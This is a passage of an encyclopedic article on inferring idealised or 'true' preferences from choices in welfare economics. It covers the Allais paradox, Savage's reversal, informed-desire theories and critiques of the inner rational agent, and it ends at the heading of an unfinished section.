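# Inferring an agent's idealised preferences from choices made under rational deliberation

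## Choices, preferences and the idea of ideal deliberation

An agent's idealised preferences are the preferences the agent would hold after full, error-free deliberation. The notion matters most in welfare economics, which studies whether policies leave people better or worse off. Welfare economists traditionally judge this by people's preferences, which they infer from people's choices. But people choose in haste, misunderstand their options, and sometimes disown a choice on reflection. Some economists and philosophers have therefore proposed setting aside the faulty choices and recovering the preferences that would have guided people had they deliberated fully and without error. Authors call these preferences "purified", "latent", "true" or "normatively relevant".

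### Preferences, utility and lotteries

A preference relation is a ranking of options built from pairwise comparisons. The basic comparison is weak preference, in which the agent ranks x at least as high as y. If the agent also ranks y at least as high as x, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers x. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. Nineteenth-century utilitarians used "utility" to mean a balance of pleasure over pain, but most economists now use it to mean only this numerical record of a ranking.

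Many options have uncertain results. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffle tickets a person receives. The standard theory multiplies out the probabilities and treats the result as one simple lottery. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, warns that agents may be unable or unwilling to see the original and simplified lotteries as the same. This problem is related to framing. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that does not change what the options are, such as the order of the items on a menu.

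Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice among lotteries, rests on four axioms, that is, rules that a consistent set of preferences is assumed to obey:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
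- Independence: if the agent ranks p at least as high as q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves that ranking as it was, and conversely.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s led to the theorem that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by their expected utility for some utility function u. Expected utility is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, which can vary just as they do between the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

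### Reading preferences off choices

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring preferences from choices. If a commuter could take the bus or the train and takes the train, the analyst records that the commuter ranks the train at least as high as the bus, since a single choice cannot show whether the preference is strict. With enough such records and the axioms, the analyst can infer a complete ranking and a utility function that represents it.

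Inferring preferences from choices is appealing partly because anyone can observe a choice such as a purchase, whereas another person's well-being is unobservable and reports of it are hard to check. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms became the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, wanted a person's decisions to be enough, at least in principle, to determine their preferences, without asking what goes on in their head. The approach also has an ethical appeal, because economists who go by people's own choices do not have to decide for them what is good for them. If a commuter freely takes the train, a policy that forces them onto the bus makes them worse off by their own standards, other things equal.

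Both parts depend on people's choices matching their preferences. Decision theorists usually take this match for granted, as Mongin notes, and the best-known case against doing so involves Savage himself.

### The Allais problem

In May 1952 the French research centre CNRS held a conference in Paris on decision under risk. Savage presented his axioms there. Maurice Allais, a French economist who thought the theory mistaken, put two hypothetical choices to Savage during a lunch break, an episode that Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine in detail. Allais published the problem with prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. Savage (1972), in the second edition of a book that first appeared in 1954, restated it in dollars:

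| Situation | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; $500,000 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | $500,000 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and the chance of a larger one in Gamble 2 does not seem worth even a small risk of winning nothing. With Gambles 3 and 4, the agent will probably win nothing either way, the chances of winning (0.11 and 0.10) look nearly the same, and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

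No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(5) and u(25) for the utilities of the three prizes, in units of $100,000. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

u(5) > 0.10 u(25) + 0.89 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(5) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(5) > 0.10 u(25) + 0.01 u(0).

The preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires

0.10 u(25) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(5) + 0.89 u(0),

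and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(25) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(5).

This is the reverse of the earlier result. The contradiction holds whatever utilities we assign to the sums of money, so we cannot reconcile the two choices by supposing that the chooser is very cautious about money or values a second million much less than the first.

Most theorists attribute the conflict to independence. Each gamble consists of an 11 per cent part and an 89 per cent part. Within each situation, the 89 per cent part is the same for both options, $500,000 in the first situation and nothing in the second. In both situations, the 11 per cent part is a choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. By independence, the shared part should make no difference, so anyone who takes the sure sum in one situation should take its counterpart in the other. Mongin points out that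 the conflict could instead come from treating a two-stage lottery and its multiplied-out version as the same thing.

Studies differ on how many people choose as Savage did. In a poll that Allais began in 1952, 46 per cent of answers violated expected utility. Mongin reports rates between 27 and 61 per cent across five studies from 1968 to 1979. Most were at 42 per cent or below, and the highest came from an experiment whose designers had chosen their numbers skilfully. Violations follow Allais's pattern much more often than the opposite one. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the effect fragile. It is most likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, and it reverses in some designs. It is therefore safer to say that "many people" choose this way than that "most people" do. For welfare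 economics, the exact share matters less than how to interpret the pattern when it occurs.

Allais thought that people who chose this way could be rational. Mongin shows that almost everyone at the Paris conference already accepted that real people fail to maximise expected utility, and that they disagreed about whether a rational person should. In Allais's view, a very prudent person has good reason to give weight to certainty when it is available, and may sensibly choose the larger average gain when both options are risky. He required only three things of a rational agent: a consistent ranking, the use of objective probabilities where they are known, and a refusal to choose an option with worse chances at every level of gain. The pair of choices meets all three requirements.

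### Savage's change of mind

Savage went back to the problem and laid it out differently. Suppose that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles every gamble, with prizes as follows, again in units of $100,000:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Gamble 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, the choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. The choice matters only if one of the first eleven comes up, and in that case the two situations are identical. He then asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he would not. So he kept his preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

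The argument relies on Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Roughly, if a person would prefer option A on learning that some event has happened, and would not prefer option B on learning that it has not, then the person should prefer A without knowing whether it has happened. Dietrich and colleagues stress that Savage changed his answer by reasoning about the gambles themselves, step by step, in a way that seemed right to him, and not merely because his theory required it.

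Savage wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error". He knew this sounded odd, since in an important sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", so he explained it with an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference feels trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

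The example is persuasive, but Savage did not say why the ticket table prompts the right comparison. The car and the radio cost the same under either description, and the four gambles keep the same chances and prizes. Only the frame changes, and with it the comparison that comes to mind. As Dietrich and colleagues observe, the original wording prompts people to compare a 0.90 chance of nothing with a 0.89 chance, which looks like a small difference, while the ticket table prompts them to compare a 0.01 chance with no chance at all, which looks like a large one. The axioms also do not determine which choice Savage should have changed, since he could equally have restored consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He also admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers.

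What Savage did offer was a test. Anyone who keeps such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation, he wrote, must abandon or modify the principle. Allais, too, proposed to study rationality by looking at how rational people in fact choose. The two men disagreed about the verdict while giving similar authority to a sensible person's considered judgement. (Later experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, among them, have given laboratory subjects a second look of this kind, with mixed results overall.)

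### Manifest and true preferences

Savage's first answers were untutored choices, made before any prompt to reflect on them. His later answers were reconsidered choices, which an agent confirms or revises after seeing a conflict or being asked to think again. The episode suggests revising the revealed preference approach so that the analyst infers preferences from the choices a person would make after deliberating well, and treats actual choices as evidence of those choices that varies in quality.

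The economist John Harsanyi gave an early statement of this idea in his 1977 essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Harsanyi was a utilitarian who defined the good of society in terms of people's preferences. He accepted a principle of preference autonomy, by which the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Yet he thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as sensible ones. He therefore distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may stem from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from their true preferences. These are the preferences the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, thought the matter through as carefully as anyone could, and were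 in the mental state that best favours choosing rationally. On this view, to call something bad for a person who wants it is to claim that the want conflicts with the person's own preferences at a deeper level.

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice from the social good even when they survive reflection, so true preferences did not settle every moral question for him. He also conceded that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones.

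The definition does not clearly settle the Allais problem. Savage had all the facts, accurately described, when he gave his first answers. Whether those answers were careless, or came from a poor state of mind for rational choice, depends on whether a rational person may give certainty as much weight as Allais did, which is the point in dispute. Later authors disagree about the conditions of good deliberation, and some doubt that it would produce a single set of preferences. The idea has still had practical influence. Dietrich and colleagues describe how behavioural economists commonly treat violations of the axioms as errors that mask consistent latent preferences, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences.

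The chooser in these definitions need not be human. A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In a program trained to play a video game, the policy maps images of the screen to button presses; in a language model, it maps the text so far to the text that comes next. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and training or planning aims at a high total. Designers often write the reward function themselves, so they may know it exactly, but a policy that earned high reward in training may not behave in new situations as though it ranked outcomes by that reward. Someone who wants to predict or direct such a system is therefore in much the same position as the welfare economist. Both have a record of choices, some of which may shift with the wording of the question, and they cannot tell from the record alone which choices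 reflect a stable ranking, if there is one.

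## What preferences after ideal deliberation are, and whether they exist

Harsanyi's account of true preferences is one of several accounts of ideal deliberation by philosophers and economists, who have idealised different things. The details matter because a definition may describe a deliberator who could not exist, or one who could arrive at several different rankings. In either case, there would be no definite ranking for an analyst to infer from the person's choices.

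### Three versions of the ideal

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt asked which of a person's existing desires would survive exposure to facts and logic. Without being told what to want, the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant available information and corrects any errors of logic. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive. Suppose a woman dislikes all dogs because one bit her when she was four. Her dislike is irrational in Brandt's sense if it would fade as she repeatedly called to mind how harmless most dogs are. If it would persist whatever she learned, it is rational, however odd it looks to other people.

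The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that we imagine two versions of the same person, an actual self and an informed self who serves as its adviser. The informed self has full and vivid knowledge of the actual self and its circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The actual self's good is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation and limitations. For example, a tourist who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but would want their lost, uninformed self to carry one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics of such theories see Railton's version as an improvement, because it does not assume that the informed self and the actual self have the same interests.

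Economists tend to state the ideal more briefly. *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, popularised policies that steer people by changing how their options are presented. Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control". They also say they want to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

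| | Brandt | Railton | Thaler and Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Everything relevant and available, brought vividly to mind | Full and vivid knowledge of the self and its circumstances | Complete |
| Reasoning | No errors of logic | No errors about facts or about means to ends | Full attention, unlimited cognitive ability |
| Willpower | No special condition | The adviser takes the actual self's weaknesses into account | Complete self-control |
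| Time | Enough to repeat the exposure until desires settle | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Held fixed | Desires that facts and logic do not dislodge | The actual self's situation and limitations | The person's own view of what makes them better off |

Each version of ideal deliberation has to keep something about the person fixed, or the resulting preferences would not be that person's. This gets harder the more the deliberator is improved. Fumagalli quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a self with "radically different brain endowments and capacities" is a different individual, and so cannot judge the original person's welfare.

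### Whether one viewpoint can hold all the relevant experience

Full information about a way of life seems to include what it is like to live it. Someone deciding whether to become a monk or a soldier can read about both, but a fully informed adviser would need something closer to first-hand knowledge. The philosophers David Sobel (*Ethics*, 1994) and Connie Rosati (*Ethics*, 1995) argued that no single viewpoint can contain all of this knowledge.

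One difficulty is that some experiences depend on not having had others. If a woman has spent her whole life in a closed religious community, part of what her life is like comes from her never having known any other. An adviser who remembers ten years as a banker cannot know that life as she knows it.

If the adviser lives through each possible life in turn, the order may also affect the advice. Someone who tries luxury before simplicity may find the simple life bleak, while someone who tries them the other way round may find luxury wasteful. Two advisers could therefore live through the same set of lives and give opposite advice, and the requirement of full information does not settle which order is correct. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, the verdict would be a reaction to a sudden flood of memories from incompatible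 lives, and we have little reason to trust it. Rosati also doubted that the actual person would have to accept the verdict, because the fully informed person, she wrote, "may not be someone whose judgments" the actual person "would recognize as authoritative".

These objections are strongest when the options are whole lives. A person choosing between two snacks can taste both, although even then an apple may seem sour right after chocolate.

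Fumagalli defends preference-based theories but gives up the fully informed adviser. He distinguishes the actual preferences people have, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and considered judgement, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He classes Sobel's and Rosati's arguments as objections to theories of ideal preferences and does not try to answer them, since he thinks those theories are untenable anyway. Theories of informed preferences set more modest conditions, such as transitivity and accurate information about the available options. Information and consistency come in degrees, and Fumagalli allows the required degree to vary with the person and the decision. On this approach, someone choosing a health insurance plan needs to know what it costs and covers, but need not have lived through every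 illness.

Fumagalli argues that satisfying informed, consistent preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. A person with false information may fail to achieve their goals. A person with intransitive preferences may pay a small fee for each of several exchanges and end up with what they had at the start, minus the fees. Fumagalli also makes the stronger claim that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson think that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well. Fumagalli replies that it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare without relying on some theory of what welfare is.

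The defence avoids the impossible adviser, but if the required amount of information varies from case to case, someone has to set it, and two sensible settings may produce different preferences. Fumagalli accepts that an analyst may sometimes recover only a range. Suppose a man would pay at most $3 for an object under one description and at most $7 under another. The analyst can say that he gains by buying it for $2 and loses by buying it for $8, but nothing definite about prices between $3 and $7. This is useful, but it is less than the complete ranking that expected-utility theory requires.

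### The inner rational agent

A different objection applies to everyday choices as much as to choices between lives. Behavioural welfare economists try to assess welfare while accepting that people often choose inconsistently. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists have no good reason to think that people would have consistent preferences once their errors were removed.

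A seemingly irrelevant feature of a choice can change what people choose. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as much because one has just been given it, but we cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

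Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When several suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive supplier has presumably made a mistake, because price ranks the suppliers independently of the customer's judgement. There is no obvious equivalent ranking for a choice between a mug and some money, or between an apple and a chocolate bar.

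Economists call such choices mistakes by comparing them with latent preferences, which the person would reveal without limits of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. They assume that these preferences would not vary with context but, according to Infante and colleagues, do not describe the reasoning that would produce them. The economists proceed as though each person were a rational agent inside a psychological shell that gives the agent poor information, gets its calculations wrong and fails to carry out its decisions. They then try to work out what the agent would have decided if the shell had worked properly.

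No economist believes this picture literally, and Infante and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They object that it leaves rational choice itself unexplained. Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, as Kahneman and others have done, does not help, because nobody has shown that System 2 can produce a complete and context-free ranking on its own. System 2 evolved later, and its main role may be to help when System 1 runs into difficulty.

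The Allais problem shows how easily an analyst who accepts this picture can find errors. Many people care more about the difference between a 99 per cent chance and certainty than about the difference between a 10 and an 11 per cent chance. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker propose fitting a model in which people distort probabilities in this way, then replacing the distorted values with the true ones, so that the corrected model satisfies expected-utility theory. But people who face the Allais problem have just been told the probabilities, and if asked the chance of winning nothing in the riskier gamble in the first pair, they would answer 1 per cent. They choose *as if* they held false beliefs, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to conclude that they actually reason from such beliefs.

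### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something in front, so she may as well choose the arrangement that is best for the customers. To judge what is best by the customers' own standards, she must know what they would prefer if the arrangement did not influence them, but the example assumes that it does.

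Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is in front, and would even pay a little extra for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of an IBM supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all the information in any publication or database, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's latent preferences. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food whichever was in front.

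He might not, because he might describe his options as Joe does. Joe can describe his choice as one between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", or between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". Under these descriptions, Joe faces different options on the two occasions, so his choices are consistent. They conflict only if we treat cake at the front and cake at the back as the same thing. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory does not determine which things are the same, so someone who reasons perfectly by its standards could still describe the options as Joe does.

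Suppose, however, that sound reasoning does rule out position as a reason for choosing. Hausman, for instance, defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant to how much they value the options. SuperReasoner then cannot judge the cake to be more valuable merely because it is in front. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this does not settle how much weight to give health against enjoyment. He could carry out any procedure that derived the correct weights from the facts, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a procedure exists. He may therefore finish reasoning without preferring either option.

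He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever food is in front. He has enough self-control to resist it if he had concluded that the other food was better, but he hasn't, so following the inclination breaks no principle of sound reasoning. He takes cake on one day and fruit on another, depending on the display, without making a mistake on either day.

Infante and colleagues doubt that a fully rational agent must have complete preferences, and they add that the usual argument from exploitation does not prove it. Someone who never trades cannot lose money through a series of trades, even though what they end up with depends entirely on what they had at the start. Even if rationality did require complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap in his arbitrarily, perhaps by tossing a coin and keeping to the result. The director could not know how the coin had landed, and the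 resulting preference would hardly be one that Joe already had.

The argument depends on Joe's reasons leaving the choice open. If he had severe diabetes and cared a great deal about staying alive, his reasons would presumably settle it. The example shows that an analyst could remove every error of reasoning and still find the choice varying with the display, but it does not show that idealised preferences never exist.

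### Hausman's reply and Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied in the same journal that we can correct a person's preferences without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe usually worries about his health and looks, and deeply regrets it whenever he gorges on sweets. We can infer that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and that he would be better off choosing fruit. This conclusion rests on facts about the real Joe, and he can confirm or dispute it. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias.

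Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding some details about Joe. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks life should leave some room for spontaneity. When he is hungry and looking at cake, he decides this is an occasion for pleasure. Later he notices his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. His regret at the mirror shows that he weighs things differently there, but it would take further argument to show that he weighs them correctly.

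We could ask Joe which setting best represents his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is when we ask. A similar problem arises in unbiased experiments. An experimenter can learn which of two options people prefer by asking them to choose one, or by asking how much money each is worth to them. Both methods seem fair, but for some pairs of options, people systematically choose one and put a higher price on the other. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

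Infante and colleagues also argue that we have no general reason to think context-free latent preferences exist at all, which differs from the familiar complaint that such preferences are hard to discover. A psychologist can explain Joe's choices by showing how the display affects his attention and how his attention affects the weight he gives to pleasure and health. Calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to that explanation.

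Hausman's method seems sound when the evidence is consistent. If Joe regretted the cake an hour later, the next morning and before his next meal, and asked his friends to stop him from buying more, most people would conclude that he preferred not to eat it. Infante and colleagues designed their version of Joe so that the evidence would be mixed. Neither side tried to find out how many real people resemble their Joe.

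### Coherence instead of a hidden process

A proposal published in 2022 avoids the inner agent by replacing a procedural view of rationality with a structural one. On the procedural view, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning in the right way. The structural view counts a person as rational if their attitudes fit together, however they formed them. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that he can do so only by choosing the fruit and that the choice is up to him. Structural rationality then requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he doesn't, he might notice the mismatch himself, or a friend might point it out. His purified preferences are those he would have if he changed his attitudes as little as possible to make them coherent.

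This definition does not require any rational process inside Joe. Fumagalli defends informed preferences similarly, because his conditions of information and consistency do not concern how people form their preferences.

Joe can often restore coherence in more than one way. He could stop intending to eat the cake or stop intending to stay healthy. Each option is a single change, so neither is obviously closer to his present attitudes. Under the 2022 proposal, the analyst can break such ties with general knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that good health usually benefits people.

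Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that the problem is widespread. She grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person must satisfy expected-utility theory and so must have complete and stable preferences. This requirement still does not tell people which preferences to have. One of her examples concerns three equally priced flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
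|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A tenant who prefers whichever of two flats has more advantages will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and closeness to nature, and C to E for its commute and closeness to nature. These preferences form a cycle. The tenant could make them transitive by reversing any one of them, and may have no underlying view about how to trade a shorter commute against a larger living room. The Allais problem is similar, since Savage could have restored consistency by changing either of his choices.

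Thoma says that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it is a fallacy to infer that we can already measure their welfare precisely. Before the tenant has settled on a ranking, there may be no fact about which flat serves their interests best. She also objects to breaking ties by appeal to health, because the analyst then relies on a view about what is good for people as well as on the person's own attitudes. That may be justified, but Thoma thinks analysts should do it openly and under democratic control.

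Infante and colleagues similarly suggest that economists whose models need a consistent ranking can impose one without claiming to have discovered it. For comparison, a researcher who maps unemployment may have to assign one home address to someone who has two, but does not claim to know which is the real home. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient could likewise impose consistency on the patient's earlier survey answers, without claiming that the patient's preferences had been consistent all along.

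### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, formalise the underlying conflict. They define a context by the features that influence a choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. For example, a voter may favour a candidate because the candidate appears often on social media, while the theorist thinks that only the candidate's policies and honesty should matter. The voter might disagree with the theorist about which features are relevant.

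Let γ and δ stand for any two contexts. Write C(γ) for the ranking that the person's choices show in context γ, and W(γ) for the ranking of what is better for the person in that context. The four axioms are:

- Normative individualism: x is better than y in a given context only if the person chooses x over y in at least one context. If the person chooses x over y in every context, then x is better.
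- Choice context-independence: C(γ) = C(δ) for all γ and δ, so the person chooses in the same way in every context.
- Normative context-independence: W(γ) = W(δ) for all γ and δ, so what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: W(γ) = C(γ) for every γ, so what is better for the person in each context is whatever the person chooses there.

Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave. The other three are principles about how to assess welfare.

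Normative individualism and choice context-independence together imply the other two axioms. Suppose x were better than y in one context and y better than x in another. By normative individualism, the person would choose x over y in the first context and y over x in the second, which choice context-independence rules out. So the welfare ranking must be the same in every context. If the person chooses x over y in one context, then by choice context-independence they do so in every context, and by normative individualism x is better. So the welfare ranking matches the choices. As long as economists assumed that choices did not vary with context, they never had to decide whether they cared about stable welfare or about deferring to people's choices, because both led to the same answer.

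People's choices can depend on how the same options are described. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but when it was described to a second group as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did.

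In Joe's case, consumer sovereignty implies that whichever food is in front, cake or fruit, is better for him. Normative context-independence implies that the same food is better for him on both occasions, so the two principles conflict. Normative individualism does not settle the matter, because Joe chooses each food in some context but doesn't choose either one in every context.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022), an earlier paper on the same four axioms, shows that two attractive principles conflict whenever choices vary with context. This result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "an impossibility result", suggests. It does not rule out every method of finding idealised preferences, and the paper concludes only that a general strategy "might be impossible".

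An analyst can respond by giving up one of the principles. Thaler and Sunstein keep stable welfare but give up consumer sovereignty, since they allow that people choose wrongly. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross do the same when they judge people's insurance choices against attitudes to risk estimated in the laboratory. In both cases, the analyst needs a reason to trust one setting over the others. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead rely only on choices that do not conflict across contexts. All four axioms hold for these choices, but Bernheim and Rangel accept that many pairs of options will go unranked. Kahneman proposed measuring pleasure and pain directly, which makes welfare independent of choice and so abandons both consumer sovereignty and normative individualism.

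Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare the problem to voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that no single voter always gets their way. If we treat Joe in each context as a separate voter, an analyst who always sides with Joe at the mirror makes that Joe a dictator over the others. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest the comparison as a subject for research and do not prove a similar theorem for a single person. A dictator may also be less troubling within one person than among citizens, because a citizen who is denied a vote has a complaint, while few people would object to ignoring what they wanted when they were drunk.

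Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, prefers to keep consumer sovereignty and give up the idea of stable welfare. In his opportunity approach, people should have the chance to get whatever they may turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit gives Joe this opportunity, and nobody has to work out which is better for him. Sugden thinks of each person as taking responsibility for their past, present and future actions, including those they would now prefer not to have taken. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that the approach has little to offer smokers struggling to quit. They also doubt that it can distinguish fair marketing, such as a baker's display of her best desserts, from manipulation, such as a supermarket's use of scent to alter customers' moods.

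### Which choices are evidence of welfare

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira compares three kinds of choice as evidence of what is good for people by their own judgement, without settling what welfare consists in. His main example comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for the following week and then let them choose again a week later. Between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had first chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one. Ferreira imagines that Norah does the same, first choosing an apple and then taking a Snickers bar.

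An analyst who counts only context-independent choices, which stay the same across times and contexts, reaches no conclusion about Norah. An analyst who counts only reason-based choices, which are made after rational deliberation, concludes that the apple is better for her if people deliberate more calmly a week ahead than when the food is in front of them.

Ferreira proposes relying on confirmed choices, the past choices that a person would want to repeat at the time of the assessment. The analyst asks Norah what she would now want herself to choose in each of the two situations. If she would want the Snickers in both, only her choice of the Snickers counts, and the Snickers is better for her. This question differs from asking what she thinks she would choose. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked 929 people both questions about a series of hypothetical decisions, and the two answers differed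 in 28 per cent of 7,302 pairs.

The other kinds of evidence can mislead in ordinary cases. Suppose Norah thinks carefully about travel insurance and buys the standard policy, but later wishes she had bought the premium one. Her choice followed deliberation, and no other choice of hers contradicts it, so an analyst using either of those tests would conclude that the standard policy was better for her. An analyst who asked her would learn of her regret and set the choice aside.

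People also change their minds. For years Norah ordered pork chops, but since 2021 she has ordered the vegetarian roast because she has come to oppose animal suffering. Her old orders conflict with her new ones, so an analyst who looks for context-independent choices cannot say which dish is better for her, even though she no longer accepts her reasons for ordering pork. The same problem arises when someone learns that a belief behind their earlier choices was false.

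A taste for variety also produces conflicting choices. Someone who has fish one day and pasta the next may be happy with both decisions, whether or not they deliberated beforehand, and have no wish to settle on one. Habit creates a separate problem for the reason-based test. People often have good reasons for things they do without thinking, so an analyst who discards every unreflective choice will discard many that the people who made them would endorse.

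Consistent behaviour can also mislead. Ferreira borrows an example in which smoking is worth 2 to a healthy person and not smoking is worth 1, while to an unhealthy person they are worth 0 and −1. Smoking is worth one unit more in either state of health, but smokers become unhealthy and end up with 0, whereas non-smokers stay healthy and keep getting 1. If Norah wrongly believes that her health will not change, she will smoke every time, and an analyst who relies on context-independent choices will conclude that smoking is better for her. If she now says that she wants to quit, Ferreira's test does not settle whether smoking is better for her, because her choices conflict with her considered wish.

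A confirmed choice shows what a person endorses when asked, which may be a poor guide to what they would endorse at other times. Suppose Norah enjoyed the theatre last Wednesday but does not want to go today because she was out drinking last night. Her friend Maria should not take her today, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she should not invite Norah next week. People may also answer dishonestly or without the relevant facts, and the wording of the question may influence their answers. For difficult decisions, Ferreira recommends asking under favourable conditions, for instance by giving impartial advice, presenting the options in several ways and pointing out inconsistencies.

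These conditions bring back some of the original problem, because someone has to decide what counts as favourable, and Joe might still confirm the fruit at the mirror and the cake in the cafeteria. An advantage of Ferreira's approach is that Joe, not the analyst, decides which of his choices should stand. But Ferreira acknowledges that even the choices a person confirms may form a cycle rather than a consistent ranking, in which case they do not identify a best option.

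## Building a preference ordering from selected choices

The analyst first records each choice together with its frame and discards the choices that seem unreliable. The analyst then needs a rule for deriving a preference ordering from the rest.

### Recording and discarding choices

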